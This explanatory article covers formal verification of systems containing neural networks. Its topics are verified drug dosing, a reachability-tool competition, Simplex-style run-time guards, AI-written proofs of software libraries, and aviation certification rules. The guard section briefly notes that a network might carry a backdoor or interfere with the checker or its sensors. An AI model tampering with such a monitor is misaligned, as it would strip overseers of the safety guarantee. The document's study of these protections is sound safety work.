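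The converter turns the downloaded model file into a program. Since an ONNX file does not specify the order of arithmetic operations, two converters can produce programs that round differently, and both can be considered correct. When Manino and colleagues converted contest networks to C, they tested the known counterexamples for 208 false properties. For two of the properties, none of the counterexamples still worked. The opposite error, in which conversion makes a safe network unsafe, would be much worse for a carmaker and harder to notice.

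Compilers may rearrange calculations to make them faster. The verified compiler CompCert preserves the meaning of C programs, but it doesn't compile code for graphics processors.

The compiled program calls a runtime library for functions such as tanh. The C language leaves the exact results of these functions to each library, so a proof that assumes one library may not hold for another. CORE-MATH, a library with formally verified algorithms, removes this doubt for the functions it includes, though it has no square root. Basic arithmetic can also vary, as when the machine-learning library TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero. Murray has extended the theory to cover this on paper, but the proof is not machine-checked.

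Chips add further variations, such as multiplying and adding in a single step with one rounding instead of two. Murray leaves these combined operations and low-precision accelerators to future work. A cryptographic proof of which model produced a single answer can remove the need to trust the library and the chip for that answer, provided the model's arithmetic is defined exactly.

No verifier covers every combination of compiler, library and chip, so Jia and Rinard recommend that a verifier's developers state which implementations its proofs apply to. A carmaker could then check its own combination against that statement, and would have to check again after each update to any of the three.

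## Systems with learned parts that have been proved safe

Researchers have proved safety properties of complete systems that contain a neural network. These systems are small, and their networks take a few measurements as input instead of images. But the proofs cover the whole feedback loop, in which the network acts on the rest of the system and then responds to the result, and some show that the properties hold indefinitely.

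### A network that chooses drug doses

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little may not cure the patient, and too much can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose a dose every 12 hours and proved that its doses cannot push the drug's concentration in the blood above a safe limit, however long treatment lasts.

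They used a simple standard model that treats the body as a single container. After a dose D, the concentration t hours later is

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. For several doses, the model adds up the curves.

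The specification says that the total must never exceed the limit, C_safe. A neural network verifier can't check this directly, because it involves exponentials and an unlimited number of doses. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the network alone that would imply it. If the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose f(c), the property is

c + m · f(c) ≤ C_safe,

where m is the peak concentration that one unit of the drug produces. For a given patient m is just a number, so this is a linear inequality, which verifiers can handle.

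Suppose a patient eliminates half of the drug in their blood every six hours and absorbs new doses at twice that rate, and V is 50 litres. A dose then peaks after six hours, and each 100 milligrams adds 1 milligram per litre at the peak. If the limit is 20 milligrams per litre, a first dose of 1,000 milligrams is safe because it peaks at 10. After 12 hours the concentration has fallen to 7.5, so the next dose can be at most 1,250 milligrams.

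The proof that this property is enough uses induction over the doses. When a dose is due, the concentration is within the limit. The time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so every earlier dose is past its peak and what remains of it can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and the property ensures that this fits under the limit, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The calculation is slightly cautious, because the old drug declines while the new dose is still rising. In the example, the concentration after the second dose actually peaks at about 17 milligrams per litre.

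The researchers wrote the property once in Vehicle, a language for specifying what networks must do. Vehicle translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou and into a statement for the proof assistant Rocq. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units. Marabou proves that it satisfies the inequality for every concentration up to the limit and for all temperatures, white blood cell counts, ages and weights within stated ranges. Rocq checks the induction.

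Sirman and colleagues adjusted the property near the limit because the exported network always outputs a slightly positive dose, but a patient exactly at the limit must receive none. They require a negligible output whenever the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and count anything that small as zero.

They acknowledge that the link between Marabou and Rocq is weak. Rocq takes Marabou's result as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof, and the result comes with no certificate. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore invalidate the theorem. Marabou has reported false proofs before, though for other types of network.

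They also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. They trained it on doses that a fixed rule gave to 50 simulated patients, because they wanted only to show that a trained network could meet the property. A network that always gave a negligible dose would also meet the property but leave patients untreated.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on how accurately its model describes the body. The model describes a drug that patients swallow, whereas doctors give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections. It also assumes that each patient's constants stay the same, so the theorem no longer applies if the kidneys start to fail and clear the drug more slowly. The total in the published theorem includes only the doses the controller gave, so it is too low for a patient who already had some of the drug in their blood. The same induction would cover that patient if the total included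 the earlier drug and the network received the full concentration.

Sirman and colleagues describe an earlier method, VerSAILLE, that divides the work similarly. It starts from a proof that a system stays safe forever if its controller's commands keep within certain limits, then turns those limits into a property that a verifier can check for a particular network. Its developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.

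### Proofs that cover a few seconds

Both methods require someone to find a condition that stays true from one step to the next. Other tools instead start with a range of possible states, compute a set containing every state the system could reach a moment later, and repeat. Each set is a little larger than necessary and the excess builds up, so these proofs usually cover only a few seconds of operation.

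*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition for such tools. The competition had 12 benchmark systems and four entrants: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The networks have at most a thousand units and take at most 12 numbers as input.

In the cruise-control benchmark, one car follows another, which suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 units takes the cars' speeds and the distance between them as input and sets the following car's acceleration ten times a second. The distance in metres must always be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed in metres per second, or about 52 metres at the start. This is a much stricter requirement than avoiding a collision. All four tools proved that the system meets it for the next five seconds, each in at most 3.2 seconds.

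The proof covers a narrow range of starting conditions, in which the following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, the car in front travels at 32 to 32.2, and the gap between them is 79 to 100 metres. According to the benchmark's equations, the car in front is still moving at about 23 metres per second when the five seconds end, so the proof does not cover the rest of its braking. The network also receives the exact distance as a number, so the proof does not have to specify what a camera sees.

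The aircraft benchmark uses nine networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending towards the other's altitude. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds, however the pilot follows the advice. After most advisories, the pilot can choose among three accelerations each second, and the tools had trouble covering every sequence of choices. The organisers therefore let the tools check only a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, or only one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked both strategies and got the same results.

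| Initial descent, feet per second | Always the middle choice | Always the choice that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

A single permitted sequence of choices that breaks the rule is enough to refute the original requirement, so the requirement is false for three of the four descent rates. It remains open for the slowest descent, because two strategies don't cover everything a pilot might do. The violations are not collisions, because the benchmark checks only altitude and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from passing each other when the ten seconds end.

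Results for some of the other systems were mixed:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone that must settle at a set height | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Robot that must avoid an obstacle, ordinary training | CORA proved it in 412 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 135; JuliaReach could not |
| The same robot, trained to tolerate uncertainty | all four tools proved it, CORA in 2.3 seconds |
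| Simple model of an aeroplane | three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | CORA proved it, but only for a smaller range of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking, with a speed limit that depends on distance | no tool settled it |

For the robot, CORA was about 180 times faster on the network trained to tolerate uncertainty, which shows how much training can help. For the cart, CORA reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original combinations of starting values.

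On another benchmark, a pendulum, three tools proved that the controller works, but immrax, which was checking a different system, found a violation. In the benchmark, the network issues a command 20 times a second, whereas immrax assumes that it reacts continuously. A proof therefore applies only to the command timing it assumes, and a controller that reacts faster isn't automatically safe.

### Guarding a network instead of verifying it

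Engineers can sometimes prove a system safe without proving anything about its neural network. A small program called the checker inspects each command from the network before it takes effect. If the command might be unsafe, the checker rejects it and a simple fallback controller takes over. Engineers call this run-time assurance or the Simplex architecture.

The proof requires a set of safe states, S, with three properties:

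- the system starts in S;
- from any state in S, the fallback controller keeps the system in S;
- the checker accepts a command only if every state that could result is in S.

By induction, the system never leaves S. The proof holds even if the network is badly trained or has a backdoor. But the engineers must prevent the network from interfering with the checker or its sensors, and the checker must treat a late command as a rejected one.

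Suppose the braking car has the same brakes and stationary obstacle as in the assume-guarantee proof, and the network issues a command every tenth of a second. A car at speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop, so let S be the set of states in which the obstacle is more than 5 + v²/16 metres away. Full braking keeps the car in S because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount.

At 20 metres per second, the car has to be more than 30 metres from the obstacle. If it is 33 metres away and the network outputs a command to keep the same speed, the checker allows it, because the car will still be 31 metres away at the next command. At 31 metres, the checker rejects the same command, because it would bring the car to 29 metres. The car brakes instead and stops 6 metres from the obstacle.

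The checker needs the distance to do this. If it gets the distance from the vision model, it will accept a command to keep driving whenever the model misses an obstacle. The system proof can therefore avoid assumptions about the network only if the checker gets the distance from another source, such as a radar with guaranteed accuracy.

The checker reduces performance because it must allow for the worst case. If rain could halve the effect of the brakes and the radar's reading could be wrong by a metre, the safe distance at 20 metres per second rises from 30 to 56 metres. On a dry road, the car will then brake almost twice as far from an obstacle as it needs to, even if the network would have timed the braking perfectly.

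Engineers can reduce this loss by adjusting the network's command as little as possible instead of switching to the fallback. Control barrier functions, which Sirman and colleagues mention, do this by solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

The dosing system could also use a checker. One line of code could reduce any dose above (C_safe − c)/m to exactly that amount. The theorem would then hold for any network and would no longer depend on Marabou, but the checker would not stop the network from giving too low a dose. Verifying the network would still have an advantage, because the code would then never need to change its doses.

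Some systems also lack a safe fallback. A car can usually stop and a drug pump can skip a dose, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air.

### Shared libraries without learned parts

The carmaker's numerical library is ordinary code, so engineers could in principle verify it the way others verified seL4. The difficulty used to be the amount of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, a million-line library would take about 2,300 person-years.

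Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs, which averages about 1.5 million lines per library.

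Nobody has to read those lines or trust the model that wrote them. Kleppmann (*Prediction*, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The language model corresponds to the network in the guarded car, and the proof checker corresponds to the guard.

The proved properties are limited. Developers already test these libraries by fuzzing, in which small test programs run a library on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about every input smaller than 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each of 239 test programs exits normally on any such input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code).

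The proofs cover far more inputs than any amount of fuzzing could. But they apply only to the parts of each library that the test programs use, and they assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete some of the proofs, so those proofs cover the repaired code.

A proof that a library never crashes doesn't show that it calculates correctly. A matrix routine that always returned zeros would satisfy the property unless an assertion caught the mistake. For the braking car, this kind of proof would rule out only one cause of failure, a crash in the numerical library. Such libraries also tend to use many threads or a graphics processor, which these proofs do not cover.

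Other teams have extended the approach to more common processors and to stronger properties. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86. Most desktop computers and servers use this type of processor, which is harder to model than RISC-V.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the library that implements encryption in the messaging app Signal. They proved, for instance, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified library's machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. This shows that AI-written proofs can cover whether shared code does its job, as well as whether it crashes.

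These proofs still depend on definitions that people have to check. The Signal project's proofs, about 6.5 million lines long, rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the processor. Those 26,000 lines are three times as long as the C code of seL4, and an error in them could make the proofs meaningless.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues for this reason that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved and list the proof's assumptions. Keles notes that even CompCert and seL4 had bugs despite years of expert review, and that AI now produces proofs much faster than experts can review the definitions behind them.

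### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for advanced AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people can control powerful AI only if they build it, and the machines around it, to have provable safety properties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes an approach with three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is accurate, the AI meets the specification.

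Supporters give examples such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working outside a permitted place or after a set time, and machines that make DNA but cannot make certain pathogens.

Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody has a good enough description of the most serious dangers. They point to the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail from its own bugs, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely, which also depended on the hardware and on conditions on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

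The critics consider biology even harder. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting what it does inside a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with perfect equations, simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state.

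Supporters answer that they don't need to solve that problem. A DNA machine could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse any match. It is possible to prove that the software always does this, because the claim is about how a program behaves. But the check doesn't prevent harm from a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Much of the disagreement is about whether people need this guarantee or a broader one, that the machine will never make a dangerous sequence. The critics are right that a proof of the broader guarantee is far out of reach, but that isn't a reason to reject a proof of the narrower one.

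Physicists know the laws behind everyday events, and engineers have mathematical models for bridges, circuits and engines. But engineers measure a tyre's grip on a wet road, rather than calculating it from the laws of particle physics, and allow a safety margin. A proof about the car can assume the resulting minimum grip, as the braking proof does when it assumes how quickly full braking slows the car. Such a proof is useful, but it applies only to roads with at least that much grip, and only measurements can show whether a particular road qualifies.

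Supporters give the usual answer to the objection from undecidability, which is to design systems that are easy to verify. They also predicted that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce, so that an untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof that it is safe. For software, the work on the 123 libraries and on Signal strongly supports this prediction. That work is less relevant to the dispute about the physical world, because a processor's manual defines what each instruction does and nothing equivalent exists for a biological virus.

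Even within software, some guarantees remain hard to state. Engineers can prove that a program protects its own memory, but to prove that it never harms any other computer on the internet, they would need a description of all those computers, including their undiscovered bugs.

### What aviation certifiers accept

For large passenger aircraft, aviation authorities expect a crash-causing failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't demonstrate such a low rate, so for software the authorities mainly examine how the developers worked. Aviation authorities do not require a proof that software is correct.

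The main standard, DO-178C from 2011, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers must trace the code to written requirements, test every requirement, and show that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some tests.

Neural networks don't fit this process well. Engineers can't trace a particular weight's value, such as 0.37, to a written requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercised also reveals little, because processing a single picture runs nearly all of the network's code.

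In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that adds what it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, measure the model's performance on separate test data, and monitor it in use. Formal verification can provide some of the evidence, such as evidence of robustness, but EASA doesn't expect a proof that the model is always right. The guidance covers models whose training ends before approval. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have jointly drafted a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 or ED-324.

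The guarded design has its own standard, ASTM F3269, first published in 2017. It describes how to use a monitor and a fallback to limit a complex function that developers cannot certify in the usual way. Developers then apply the strictest process to the monitor and fallback, which are ordinary code with requirements that people can write down.
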